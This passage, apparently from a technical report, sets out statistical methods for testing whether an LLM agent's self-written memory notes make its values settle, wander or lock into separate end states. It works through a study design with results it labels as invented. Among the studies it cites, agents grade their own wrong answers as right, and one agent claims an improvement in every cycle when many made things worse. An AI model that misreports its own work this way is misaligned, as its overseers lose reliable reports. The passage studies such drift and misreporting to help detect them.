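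The size of the window changed the results considerably. When the loop kept its whole history, lasting departure passed 50% near 400 tokens and levelled off at 75–80% by 1,500. Lasting arrival reached about 50% at 1,500 tokens, with a confidence interval from 41% to 61%. But the inserted passage stayed in the prompt to the end of these runs, and a loop with a single fixed point would also stay displaced under such a constant push. The windowed runs come closer to testing whether the loop returns, because the software had usually cut the passage before the final measurement.

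A short follow-up can distort results. With full history, lasting arrival was 51% for disturbances of 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000, as if very large disturbances led to less stable places. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, the dip shrank by 73%, to a size that chance could explain. About half of the original dip arose because Kaplanski had identified the "new group" at the moment of insertion, when the text was mostly the inserted passage and not the model's own writing. An experimenter who disturbs an agent's notes should likewise wait until the agent has written something before recording where the disturbance took it.

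### Why overwriting the state proves nothing

Kaplanski also tested loops in which each text replaces the one before it. Under the default procedure, the inserted passage became the next state, and nearly every run switched groups. The switch happened when the experimenter set x to a new value, before the model had applied the map F to it.

When Kaplanski instead showed the model the passage for one step without saving it, only 12% to 32% of runs switched, and some of those would presumably have switched anyway. The share of runs that switched differed between the two procedures by 14 to 34 points in loops that keep a transcript and by 60 to 80 points in loops that replace the text. Much of the replacing loops' apparent fragility came from their update rule.

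The same error is easy to make with agents that have a self-description file. If a researcher rewrites *SOUL.md* to describe a reckless assistant, and the assistant then describes itself as reckless, the result shows only that the model can read the file and repeat it. Planting notes also overwrites the state, but it is a valid test because the experimenter scores what the agent writes afterwards.

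### Restoring the self-description and keeping the memory

A developer who dislikes how an agent has changed may put its original self-description back and leave the memory alone. To test this, the experimenter takes four groups of copies through the same sessions:

- copies that keep the original description throughout;
- copies that receive an edited description and keep it;
- copies that receive the edited description and later get the original back, with the memory untouched;
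- copies that get back both the original description and the memory saved before the edit.

The residual ratio is the shift remaining in copies whose description was restored, divided by the shift in copies that are still edited. Both shifts are measured from the copies that were never edited. Copies with everything restored should behave exactly as they did before the edit. If they don't, the reset missed some other store, perhaps a search index.

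Tallam's hysteresis ratio of 0.68 is a residual ratio, and the experiment's rating scale makes it hard to interpret. The scale stopped at 7, which the edited agent already scored without memories, so the memories could not raise its score. If the shifts from the edited description (5.0 points) and the memories (3.4 points) simply add, a longer scale would have shown a shift of at least 8.4 points and a ratio of at most 0.40.

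The more serious problem is that Tallam built up the memories with five repeated messages from a user who wanted speed, one of which asked the agent to remember that momentum mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent with the original description would probably also have become more decisive after such messages, and none of the four conditions tested this. The effect that remained after the restoration may simply be compliance with a user's request. In that case outside feedback was working as intended, and there is no reason to expect a change to the self-description to remove the effect.

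Tallam's later pilot used two models and avoided the slanted messages, and its residual ratios, based on embedding distance, were 0.78 and 0.80. However, the 50 memory items were fixed text that Tallam had written in advance, and the models carry nothing over between calls, so the restored agent's prompt appears to have been the same as if nobody had ever edited its description. If so, the ratios must reflect how the 50 items affect the answers, along with ordinary sampling variation. This weakens the case that memory carried the edit forward.

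Tallam designed a larger factorial study, which crosses the conditions systematically, to separate these explanations. It calls for 2,700 answers from three models and adds one condition that restores the description and clears the memory, and another that uses filler text of the same length as the memories. Tallam points out that clearing everything gives the model exactly the control's prompt, so a comparison with that condition can show only that memory text changes the answers. The filler condition tests whether length alone explains the change. But if the researcher again writes the memories, the study still can't test whether notes that an agent writes under an edited description carry the edit onward. Testing that requires the agent to write the notes itself and a group with the original description to go through the same sessions.

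### Slow return and true hysteresis

All three regimes can produce a high residual ratio immediately after the restoration, so the experimenter has to let the restored copies keep working and then probe them again.

If the ratio starts at 0.68 and the loop settles as in the running example, the ratio falls to about 0.34 after 34 rewrites and 0.09 after 100. In a random walk, the average ratio stays at 0.68 while the copies spread further apart. With two end states, the outcome depends on which side of the boundary the memory was on when the description came back. In the saturating example with a rewrite share of 0.2, a memory left at half the maximum lean would climb to 0.72 within ten rewrites and approach 0.86. A shift that grows after the developer has removed its cause is much stronger evidence of a second end state than one that only persists.

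In a log that grows without limit, deviations fade so slowly that they can look like hysteresis. Before calling a shift permanent, the experimenter should check how fast an ordinary deviation fades in the same kind of store.

A proper test of hysteresis raises and then lowers a push, as in the earlier developer example, and waits at each step for the loop to settle. If the states on the way up and on the way down still differ with longer waits, the loop has two end states over that range. Ng and colleagues propose a different test for their desert simulation. They hypothesize that a sudden shock will remove moral boundaries that survive a gradual rise in pressure. In the one-number model, the loop would end at the same fixed point in both cases if the pressure reaches the same level and stays there. A difference in outcome would therefore suggest that the agent's state needs more than one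 number, perhaps because a shock leaves a few vivid memories and gradual pressure leaves many dull ones.

Ng and colleagues also plan to hide the original profile from some agents when they reflect. A restoration experiment needs a similar precaution, because an agent that sees its old and new descriptions side by side may respond to the comparison by trying to reconcile them.

Restoring a text can also correct an agent's behaviour without showing whether the underlying drift is gone. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) cites a benchmark of 23 models in long coding sessions, in which summarising the session didn't reliably reset a drifted persona but a single anchoring text did. It also cites a finding that persona drift mostly follows the current input and does not accumulate. If that holds for an agent's values, much of what looks like a drifted state is a response to the current prompt, and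 the anchor may only be masking it. The test is to remove the anchor, let the agent rewrite its notes, and see whether the drift returns.

If a shift survives the restoration, the experimenter next needs to find the notes that carry it. *DriftGuard* (2026) argues that a memory's wording, its relevance to the query and the model's attention to it do not reveal its effect, because harmless memories often appear alongside harmful ones. Its method neutralises one memory at a time while keeping the task and the rest of the context fixed. In a memory loop, this can miss a tendency that many notes share. If the assistant has forty anecdotes about checking with the user, neutralising any one of them will barely change the probe score, so the experimenter should also remove notes in groups. Each group should include the notes' descendants, because deleting an old rule leaves in place the records and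 newer rules that the agent wrote while following it.

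## Reading the regime from long runs

A developer may have only the saved notes of agents that ran without any planting or disturbing. These runs can still reveal the regime if there are enough copies and the analysis allows for the quirks of short series. They are also the best way to measure the writing bias c, because multiplying the average lean of settled copies by 1 − G gives c.

### Many copies from one starting state

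The experimenter starts many copies from the same notes, lets them work, and follows the variance of their leans. In the linear model, the variance after t rewrites is

r²s²·(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2t−2)).

The next t rewrites add the same sum multiplied by a^(2t), so the ratio of the variance at 2t to the variance at t is 1 + a^(2t). This ratio is 2 in a random walk, less than 2 in a loop that settles, and more than 2 in a runaway loop. Between rewrites 50 and 100, the variance grows by a factor of 1.13 at G = 0.9, 2 at G = 1, and 3.7 at G = 1.05. With no measurement error, about 60 copies give an 80% chance of telling G = 0.9 from G = 1.

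Measurement error pushes every ratio towards 1. If the true variance of a random walk doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 and the probe adds noise with a variance of 1, the measured variances are 1.5 and 2.0, and their ratio of 1.33 looks like settling. All the copies are identical at the start, so the variance of their first readings comes entirely from noise, and the experimenter can subtract it from the later variances.

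A variance that levels off does not prove that the loop has one resting point. Copies also stop spreading after they split between two end states, or when an endless log freezes. Checking whether a copy's position at one time predicts its position much later helps distinguish these cases from a single resting point. The table uses the running example, the saturating map with G = 1.5 and noise of 0.1, and a log that starts with nine notes.

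| Loop | Spread across copies | Correlation between a copy's lean at rewrite 200 and at rewrite 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Settles to one point | Levels off in one group | 0.02 |
| Random walk | Keeps growing | 0.71 |
| Two end states | Levels off in two groups | 0.98 |
| Endless log, gain of 1 | Levels off in one group | 0.99 |

Copies of a loop that settles keep swapping positions, whereas copies stuck in different end states, or frozen by a long log, do not. With too few copies, an experimenter may miss some end states. If an end state attracts a tenth of the copies, the experimenter needs 22 copies for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

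### The telephone game

Another approach starts copies from many different states and checks whether they end up alike. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did this with texts, using models that are now old. They gave a model a human-written text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They then passed the output to a fresh copy with the same instruction, and continued for 50 generations. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts. Automatic tools scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. None of these is a value in the sense of a lasting pattern of choices.

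For each combination they fitted a straight line,

final score = I + s × initial score.

If another 50 generations acted in the same way, the score would approach I/(1 − s), the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. A strength of 1 means the starting text makes no difference to the final score, and a strength of 0 means differences between the starting texts persist in full.

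Every fitted line had a slope between −1 and 1, so every combination had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was strongest when the model continued the text and weakest when it rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly settled near zero. Positivity hardly changed when the model rephrased the text, which fits the earlier argument that a faithful paraphrase has a gain close to 1. Some effects appeared only after several generations. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after the first generation but considerably more toxic text after nine.

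The method cannot tell fast settling from slow settling, because in the linear map the slope after 50 generations is a⁵⁰.

| Retention per generation | Half-life in generations | Slope after 5 generations | Slope after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |

Retentions of 0.5 and 0.9 both give a strength of about 1. With 100 chains, and final scores that vary about as much as the initial ones, the slope has a standard error of about 0.1, so any retention below about 0.97 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Differences in retention matter for an agent's notes because they determine whether the effects of an unusual week fade in a day or a month.

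Fitting the line after one, two, five and ten generations would solve this. Perez and colleagues scored every generation, so their data would allow it. The fit should start from the first model-written version, because turning human prose into model prose may change a text more than any later step. Perez and colleagues re-estimated the attractors from the first ten generations and compared them with the outputs after 50, but only by eye.

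When the slope is close to 1, the attractor's estimated position is also a long extrapolation. If the slope over 50 generations is 0.9, a chain would need about 330 generations to move halfway to its supposed attractor.

Fitting a straight line can also produce a false attractor between two real ones. Suppose that half the chains end at a positivity of 0.5 and half at −0.5, whatever text they started from. The fitted line then has a slope of 0, which implies an attractor of full strength at 0, where no chain ends. For both Llama 3 models, positivity did split into two groups. The estimated attractor for Llama3-8B was lower than for most of the other models, and it may partly be an average of the two groups' positions. Plotting the final scores before fitting a line would reveal the split.

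### How the instruction shapes a chain

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a later audit of studies that use language models to simulate societies, reran a different telephone-game experiment, in which a chain of 15 agents pass on a message in their own words. Removing one phrase from the original prompt, which told the agents to be as accurate as possible, made the meaning of the message drift significantly faster. The result did not differ significantly from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (P = 0.079), though this is weak evidence that the two are alike.

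In the map, a request for accuracy probably moves the gain towards 1, so the starting text survives, and dropping that request gives the model's own tendencies more influence. This agrees with Perez and colleagues' finding that looser instructions produce stronger attraction. But distance from the original message shows only that a chain has left its starting point, not whether it is settling somewhere else or wandering.

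The same audit reran a simulation of fake news in which the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Removing that line cut the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%. The memory studies by Ng and colleagues and by Atif and colleagues have a milder version of this problem, because their prompts included hints that values seldom change. If values stay stable under such instructions, the experimenter may only be measuring whether agents follow the prompt, so at least one group of copies should run without those instructions.

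### A negative slope and the restoring force

The regression in *Drift No More?*, the study of drifting conversations described earlier, follows each run through time instead of comparing starting points. Dongre and colleagues interpret its negative slope as a restoring force, so that high divergence tends to be followed by a decrease. In the memory model, the slope is a − 1, so adding 1 gives the retention. The third column below shows this value for their synthetic task, in which a model had to follow strict writing rules while the user made increasingly contrary requests.

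| Model and condition | Slope | Implied retention | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B with reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1, the slope that unrelated random numbers produce. If each turn's divergence is unrelated to the previous turn's, a value 3 above average is followed, on average, by an average value, so the expected change is −3. The estimated equilibrium is then the average of the series. A slope of −1 could mean a very strong pull back to equilibrium, but it could equally mean that nothing carries over from one turn to the next for a pull to act on.

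The retention of −1.44 in the last row means that each deviation returns with the opposite sign and 44% larger, so a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44 and then 2.07. Taken literally, the series would move away from 17.6 in growing swings. More likely, the estimate is unreliable because it rests on very little data. The rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report are all values that seven pairs of numbers can produce, which suggests that each line was fitted to one series of eight turns. The rule also changed during each run, as the user's requests grew more contrary and the reminders arrived at turns 3 and 6.

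Reminders did not lower the estimated equilibrium in every model, and they raised it slightly for the 70B model. Better evidence that reminders work comes from simulated customer-service conversations, where the researchers compared average divergence directly. With reminders, divergence fell by 6% to 12% in all three models tested, and a judge's rating of how well the replies fitted the user's goal rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. That comparison does not depend on a regression, but it does not show whether divergence would have kept growing in a longer conversation.

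### Why a random walk seems to return

A random walk also gives a negative slope, on average, in a short series. Suppose a value starts at 0 and a fair coin moves it up or down by 1 at each turn. Its expected change is zero at every level, so the true slope of change against level is 0. With three moves, up-up-up gives a slope of 0, up-up-down and up-down-down both give −1, and up-down-up gives −2. The four sequences that start with a downward move give the same slopes. The average is −1, and no sequence gives a positive slope.

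An eight-turn series has seven moves and 128 equally likely sequences. Of these, 118 give a negative slope, and the average slope is −0.57, as if each turn erased more than half of any deviation. The bias arises because the regression measures each value against the run's own average, which includes later values. A point above that average is often one from which the run later came down.

Slopes as steep as the 70B model's −1.05 occur in 14% of these sequences, and slopes as steep as the 8B model's −1.43 in 3%. So the 8B series would be unusual for a pure random walk, but less unusual for one measured with noise, since noise makes the slope steeper.

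Running more conversations doesn't remove the bias. Fitting a separate line to each of a thousand eight-turn random walks gives slopes that average about −0.57, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes zero. Dongre and colleagues report that the slope was negative in every resample of their conversations, but the same bias would affect each one.

Economists met this problem in prices and incomes, and they say a series with a retention of exactly 1 has a unit root. In the 1970s, the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller worked out how the usual test statistic, the estimated slope divided by its standard error, behaves in that case. In an ordinary regression on a long series, a value below −1.65 is significant at the 5% level, but for a random walk around an unknown average the threshold is about −2.86. An analyst who uses the ordinary threshold will wrongly find a restoring force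 in nearly half of all pure random walks.

The bias shrinks slowly as the series grows. In the running example, where the true retention is 0.98, estimates from runs of 100 rewrites average about 0.93 or 0.94, which implies a half-life of about ten rewrites instead of 34. Estimates from random walks of the same length average about 0.95, so the two are practically indistinguishable from a single run. A Dickey-Fuller test on one run would need something like a thousand rewrites, or nearly three years of nightly consolidation, to have a good chance of showing that the loop settles.

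### What a sound test needs

The telephone-game regression doesn't have this bias because it compares separate chains, not one chain with its own past. A sound test can combine this design with the short time steps of the conversation study. The experimenter starts copies at several known leans, lets each make the same number of rewrites, and regresses the final lean on the starting lean across copies. The slope estimates aᵗ without bias, even with few copies, because random variation during the rewrites can't affect the starting leans.

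The number of rewrites should be close to the half-life the experimenter expects. In the running example, copies that started at leans of −2 and +2 are still 4 apart on average after 34 rewrites if the loop is a random walk, but only 2 apart if it settles. A dozen copies from each starting lean, each probed once, would usually show the difference. With this much measurement noise, a change in variance would be far harder to detect than the gap between the groups.

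If the only available series are undisturbed, the analyst should run the same regression on simulated random walks and on pure noise of the same length, and check whether the real slope falls outside the range of slopes from each. The analyst can estimate how much noise to include by probing the same saved notes repeatedly. Predicting several rewrites ahead also helps, as it did with the caution probe.

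### Six models with nothing to do

Even a sound test of one model leaves open whether the end state is typical of the model or due to chance in a particular run. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models in a loop, three times each for ten cycles, with a prompt telling them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each cycle ended with a private note that opened the next one. The agents also had a store of memories and could message a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

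Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves projects and built things, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and some wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Projects | Projects | Projects |
| o3 | Projects | Projects | Projects |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Philosophy | Philosophy | Philosophy |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Philosophy | Self-experiments | Self-experiments |
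| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Philosophy | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
| Grok 4 | Philosophy | Self-experiments | Projects |

The choice of model clearly matters. Randomly assigning these 18 labels to the models would give three or more models a matching set only about 1.2% of the time. But Szeider goes too far in calling some models deterministic. If a model followed its most common pattern in 80% of runs, three runs would agree about half the time. Even a pattern that appears in only 37% of a model's runs has a 5% chance of appearing in all three.

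Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. All the models ran at 0.2 or below, which also made agreement between runs more likely. Grok ran at 0 and still showed all three patterns, so small differences, perhaps in the operator's replies, were enough to change which pattern it showed. The slides of a later talk by Szeider (2026), *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, describe the behaviour as "stable and model-specific" and list models under each pattern, but Grok is on none of the lists.

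Ten cycles are too few to show where the loop settles. According to Szeider, the agents that chose projects or philosophy did so immediately, so the pattern may be each model's first choice. The prompt contained the full record of earlier cycles, which would preserve that choice because the first entries in such a log have the most influence. The operator also gave outside feedback, and one Opus agent moved from philosophical analogies towards scientific theories after the operator challenged a connection it had drawn.

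A further test suggests that the inherited text matters as well as the model. After the tenth cycle, Szeider gave each history to all six models and asked them to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok's average rating was 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet's. GPT-5's rose much less, from 1.0 to 3.7. These ratings are self-descriptions, not choices, and the test ended once the models had given them. A test of end states would let the new model continue for many more cycles, to see whether Grok returns to its own habits after inheriting Sonnet's notes.

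### False signs of settling

Repetitive writing can make a loop look settled when it isn't. An assistant may write nearly the same note every night while a small bias builds up in a few entries of its long-term memory. Varied wording isn't reliable evidence of changing values either, as the paraphrase cycles showed. Szeider's software warned agents when their reflections became too similar, and such a warning can keep the wording changing whether or not the agent's values do.

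An agent may also report that it has settled. In another experiment described in Szeider's slides, agents faced an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was on a seven-point scale. Calling a tool that was described as restoring the system to its baseline, but did nothing, lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A neutral tool had little effect. A note such as "my priorities are now stable" may therefore reflect only the text that preceded it.

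A full memory file can stop the loop. If the file exceeds its size limit and the software cuts off the newest entries, the agent keeps writing but its new notes never reach the prompt. The rewrite share is then 0, and the lean stays where it was. If copies on a random walk filled their files at rewrite 50, they would stop with a standard deviation of 0.71, and their variance would level off as if they had settled. Comparing the text that the software loads at successive sessions reveals the problem. The walk resumes once someone trims the file.

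A probe's score can also reach the end of its scale. If an agent with an empty memory asks first in 38 of 40 dilemmas, its score can rise by only two, even if its notes become far more cautious. The spread between copies also shrinks as their scores approach the maximum, which looks like convergence. This may explain part of the strong attraction that Perez and colleagues found for toxicity, since the score cannot fall below zero. The experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing dilemmas on which the agent starts near the middle of the scale, and by adding harder ones if many copies approach either end.

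Task order can produce both false settling and false drift. If the last month of a run contains only routine invoices, the notes may stop changing because nothing in the work calls for caution or boldness. If every copy handles the same requests in the same order, the requests push all the copies the same way. Suppose requests account for half of the variance in a new note's lean. After 100 rewrites of a random walk, the shared half moves the whole group by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.71, which looks like a writing bias. The other half spreads the copies by only 0.71 instead of 1.0.

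Each copy should therefore receive the requests in its own random order. Paired forks that differ only in a planted disturbance should still share an order, but that order can vary from pair to pair. When the gain is above 1, shuffling matters most in the first few sessions, because the earliest differences grow the most. An agent that starts with an angry complaint may end in a different state from one that receives the same complaint in its fiftieth session, and only repeated runs with different orders can show how often that happens.

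## A study design worked through with numbers

Suppose the developer of the email assistant suspects that the assistant's notes are making it less willing to tell the user when it isn't sure. The study below tests that suspicion, using the parameters of the running example (G = 0.9, r = 0.2, s = 0.5). All of its results are invented.

### The value and its probe

Willingness to admit uncertainty is easier to check than caution. If the assistant tells the user that a payment went through, the bank statement shows whether it did.

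Rewriting may also weaken this value. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored memories through repeated extraction and consolidation, and found more and more changes to whether an event was recorded as planned, uncertain or already real. In one faulty memory, a woman's plan for an academy became a statement that she was building it. Notes that lose their hedges could make the assistant sound surer than it should, so the expected writing bias is towards confidence. If a positive lean means admitting uncertainty more often, c is −0.05 and the expected resting point is −0.5.

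In Tallam's first experiment, the score for awareness of uncertainty fell from 7.0 to 3.8 with an edited self-description and accumulated memories, and rose only to 4.0 after the original description was restored. The user's requests for speed may also account for this.

The probe has 40 questions that can't be answered with certainty from the mailbox, such as whether a supplier accepted a new date when its reply was ambiguous. The score is the number of times the assistant tells the user that it is unsure. The assumed score with an empty memory is 24, with a standard deviation of 3, as in the caution probe. Ten extra questions with clear answers would identify an assistant that hedges on everything.

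Only the message to the user should count toward the score. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that when DeepSeek-Reasoner acknowledged uncertainty in its visible reasoning, it rarely abstained. The score must also be able to rise and fall. The measure in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* counts only settings that get worse, which suits a search for harm but would make an unbiased random walk look like steady decline.

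### Twelve conditions and two controls

An episode is one session with the user. At each rewrite the assistant adds one note and the software drops the oldest. The study crosses three factors:

- The memory holds 8 notes or 64.
- The assistant writes a note after every episode, or one note covering eight episodes.
- The assistant gets no feedback, its own grade, or an external check.

The assistant grades each of its own answers as right or wrong, and it sees the grade when it writes the note. These grades are likely to be lenient. Asadolahi and colleagues found that, on factual questions, GPT-5.4 endorsed 41% of its own wrong answers and GPT-5.4-mini endorsed 54%.

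For the external check, a program compares each answer with a record that the assistant cannot open, and returns "right" or "wrong". *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) shows why this separation matters. In that study, an agent edited a sign-up website while simulated users, on a network the agent could not reach, determined how many sign-ups each version produced. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups failed to rise in 56% of them. A stronger model read every change, and 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse. The stronger model's errors disappeared on a task where the text showed whether the agent had succeeded.

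Telling the agent only whether its change passed the check may be enough. In a pilot, sign-ups averaged 110.0 with that feedback alone and 113.0 when the agent also saw the numbers. But the pilot was small, and its check also determined which changes to keep. In this design, the check only informs the next note, so it may have less effect.

One control starts every episode with an empty memory. It measures the agent's base disposition and shows whether the model or the software changed during the study. The other control reads notes from an unrelated run, such as one in which an assistant plans train journeys, cut to the same length as the agent's own notes. The software discards whatever this control writes, so nothing can accumulate. The experimenter should probe the unrelated notes before using them, because notes on a different topic may still push the agent's values in one direction.

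The conditions can be paired as in *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), which compared ten conditions for rewriting an agent's memory over ten simulated days, using the same three conversation histories in each. One baseline never rewrote the memory, and another rewrote it from clean transcripts. In the present study, copy 7 would receive the same sequence of requests in all 12 conditions, and copy 8 would receive a different sequence, also the same in all 12.

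### Predictions before any data

| Change to the design | If the loop settles | If it wanders | If it has two end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 notes instead of 8 | Same resting point, about seven times slower to reach | Steps about seven times smaller, still no resting point | Same two ends, more rewrites before copies part |
| One note per eight episodes | Same resting point without feedback, eight times as many episodes to reach it | Spread at most about a third as wide after the same number of episodes | Copies part after about eight times as many episodes |
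| Own grade | Slower return, resting point further towards confidence | Drift towards confidence | Both ends remain, with more copies at the confident one |
| External check | Faster return, to a point nearer the check's target | Wandering stops | Ends move closer, and merge if the check has enough weight |
| Unrelated notes | No accumulation | No accumulation | No accumulation |

A window of 8 notes permanently keeps 2/9 of a new note's lean and a window of 64 keeps 2/65, which accounts for the factor of seven. The 2/9 is close to the 0.2 in the running example.

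A grade that agrees with the notes acts like the user who approves everything, so it moves the gain towards 1 from above or below. If the grade determines a fifth of each note, a gain of 1.5 becomes 1.4. A lenient grade also marks some of the assistant's confident mistakes as right, which pushes the assistant towards confidence.

An external check with the same weight and a neutral target would lower a gain of 1 to 0.8. In the saturating example with a gain of 1.5, it would move the end states from ±0.86 to ±0.53, but they would remain separate. The check should also have more effect at the longer interval, because a note that covers eight episodes can draw on eight verdicts. A design that varied one factor at a time would miss this interaction.

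### The cost of planted notes and of long runs

An experimenter can tell G = 0.9 from G = 1 either by planting notes of known lean and scoring what the assistant writes next, or by letting many copies run and comparing their spread.

For planted notes at +1 and −1:

1. The new notes differ by 0.9 − (−0.9) = 1.8 on average if G = 0.9, and by 2.0 if G = 1. The writing bias cancels. The study must detect the difference of 0.2.
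2. With n trials per arm and note noise of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 0.5 × √(2/n).
3. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, 0.2 must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
4. Therefore n = 2 × 0.25 × 2.80²/0.2² = 98 per arm, or 196 trials.

For long runs from neutral notes:

1. After 50 rewrites the variance is 0.22 if G = 0.9 and 0.50 if G = 1, a ratio of 0.44.
2. With n runs per condition, the logarithm of the measured ratio has a standard error of about √(4/(n − 1)).
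3. The logarithm of 0.44 is about −0.82, which must again be 2.80 standard errors from zero.
4. Therefore n is about 47 runs per condition. Two conditions of 47 runs, each with 50 rewrites, take 4,700 rewrites.

Comparing two loops by the planted route takes 196 trials per arm, or 784 in all, about a sixth of the other route's 4,700. The planted route needs 24 times fewer trials only when it tests one loop against a fixed value of 1, whereas the other route compares two loops.

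Both figures also leave out scoring error. The score from one probe run has an error of 3 questions, and one unit of lean moves the score by 1.8 questions, so the error in lean measured from a single run has a standard deviation of 1.67 units. That is more than three times the note noise.

| Probe runs per reading | Planted trials per arm | Long runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect scoring | 98 | 47 |
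| 25 | 142 | 84 |
| 4 | 371 | 438 |
| 1 | 1,189 | about 3,900 |

Answering the probe may therefore take more compute than running the sessions. With 25 probe runs per reading, 284 planted trials need 284,000 answers, while with four runs per reading, 742 trials need about 119,000.

Memory size matters only to the second route. A 64-note memory still contains 14 of its starting notes after 50 rewrites and needs about 325 rewrites to reach the same variance ratio, which brings the total to roughly 30,500. Running 47 copies of all 12 conditions for that long would take about 476,000 episodes, compared with 10,600 for planting in all 12 at 98 trials per arm. A sensible compromise is to plant in all 12 conditions and save the long runs for the three with 8 notes and a rewrite after every episode, which need 7,050 rewrites.

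Zou's 30 runs cost about $1,990, or roughly $6.60 per simulated day, including the test questions. At that price, 4,700 rewrites would cost about $31,000 and 196 about $1,300. Zou's days were 130,000 tokens long, so an email session should cost much less.

### What the calculations take for granted

The note noise of 0.5 is a guess, and the number of trials needed grows with its square. If the noise is 0.7, the planted route needs 192 trials per arm. A pilot should measure the noise by repeating whole sessions from the same saved notes, and should score some fixed notes repeatedly to separate out the scoring error. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did both for agents that call software tools. The success rates of two models had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points across three full reruns, and 0.95 and 0.79 points across three judgings of fixed runs. Three repeats give only rough estimates,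 but the noise from the judge was clearly not negligible.

Turning off random sampling doesn't remove the noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs even at temperature 0. A power analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the runs needed. The same rule applies to the gain of a loop, and telling a gain of 0.95 from 1 takes 392 planted trials per arm.

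Each run counts as one observation, however many notes it produces. *GYROval* (2026) corrects for pooled repeats with a design effect of 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of readings per run and ρ is the correlation between them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting that correlation for any repeated agent test. If 47 runs save 50 versions each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, and the 2,350 versions carry as much information as about 92 independent ones. The spread calculation uses one reading per run, so it doesn't need this correction.

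Testing twelve conditions also gives twelve chances of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for this with Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result. Here that threshold is 0.05/12, and meeting it takes 172 trials per arm. Comparisons between factor levels need fewer trials per arm because they pool conditions. With 98 trials per arm in every condition, the study could detect a difference of about 0.06 in average gain between the two memory sizes.

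The planted route depends on further assumptions. One is that the gain at ±1 holds at other leans, which is doubtful because a small share of biased memories had nearly the full effect on tool settings. Planting at ±3 as well as ±1 tests this. Another is that one number describes the memory.

The remaining assumption is that the assistant treats planted notes as its own. When Zou replaced parts of a transcript with passages from *Moby-Dick*, Claude Opus 5.5 kept them out of its memory. In one run it wrote 112 notes marking content as corrupted, although its instructions never mentioned corruption. It did, however, store plausible but wrong details as fact. Planted notes that look out of place could therefore make the estimated gain too low.

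### Three invented sets of results

Each set of numbers below is invented and describes one condition, in which the agent has 8 notes and rewrites them after every episode. There are 98 trials at each planted lean and 47 long runs from neutral notes. The leans are already corrected for scoring error.

| Invented data | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New notes after planting −3 | −2.71 | −2.79 | −2.42 |
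| New notes after planting −1 | −0.93 | −1.46 | −0.84 |
| New notes after planting 0 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| New notes after planting 1 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.76 |
| New notes after planting 3 | 2.68 | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Spread of long runs after 50 rewrites | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.53 |

**Set A settles.** The gain between −1 and 1 is half the gap between the new notes, (0.84 + 0.93)/2 = 0.89, with a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.96. The slope is 0.92 from 1 to 3 and 0.89 from −3 to −1, so the response is close to a straight line.

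The experimenter then uses the gain to predict a spread of 0.45 after 50 rewrites in the long runs, whereas a random walk would give 0.71. In the invented data, the long runs have a spread of 0.45, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.57, and the copies form a single group, so these results match the prediction.

The long runs can also be used to estimate the resting point. Their average lean is −0.31 (another invented figure), and after 50 rewrites such a loop has covered about 69% of the distance to its resting point, so it should settle near −0.45. The assistant would then admit uncertainty in about 0.8 fewer questions out of 40. Dividing the planted estimates of c by 1 − G would be a much less reliable way to find the resting point, because with gains of 0.81 and 0.96 the division multiplies the bias by about 5 and 25.

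**Set B has two end states.** The slope is above 1 between −1 and 1 (1.39) and about 0.7 farther out. New notes lean further than planted notes at 1 and less far at 3, so the curve crosses the diagonal at one end state somewhere between 1 and 3, and at the other on the negative side. Planting notes only at ±3 would have given a gain of 0.92 and hidden the two end states.

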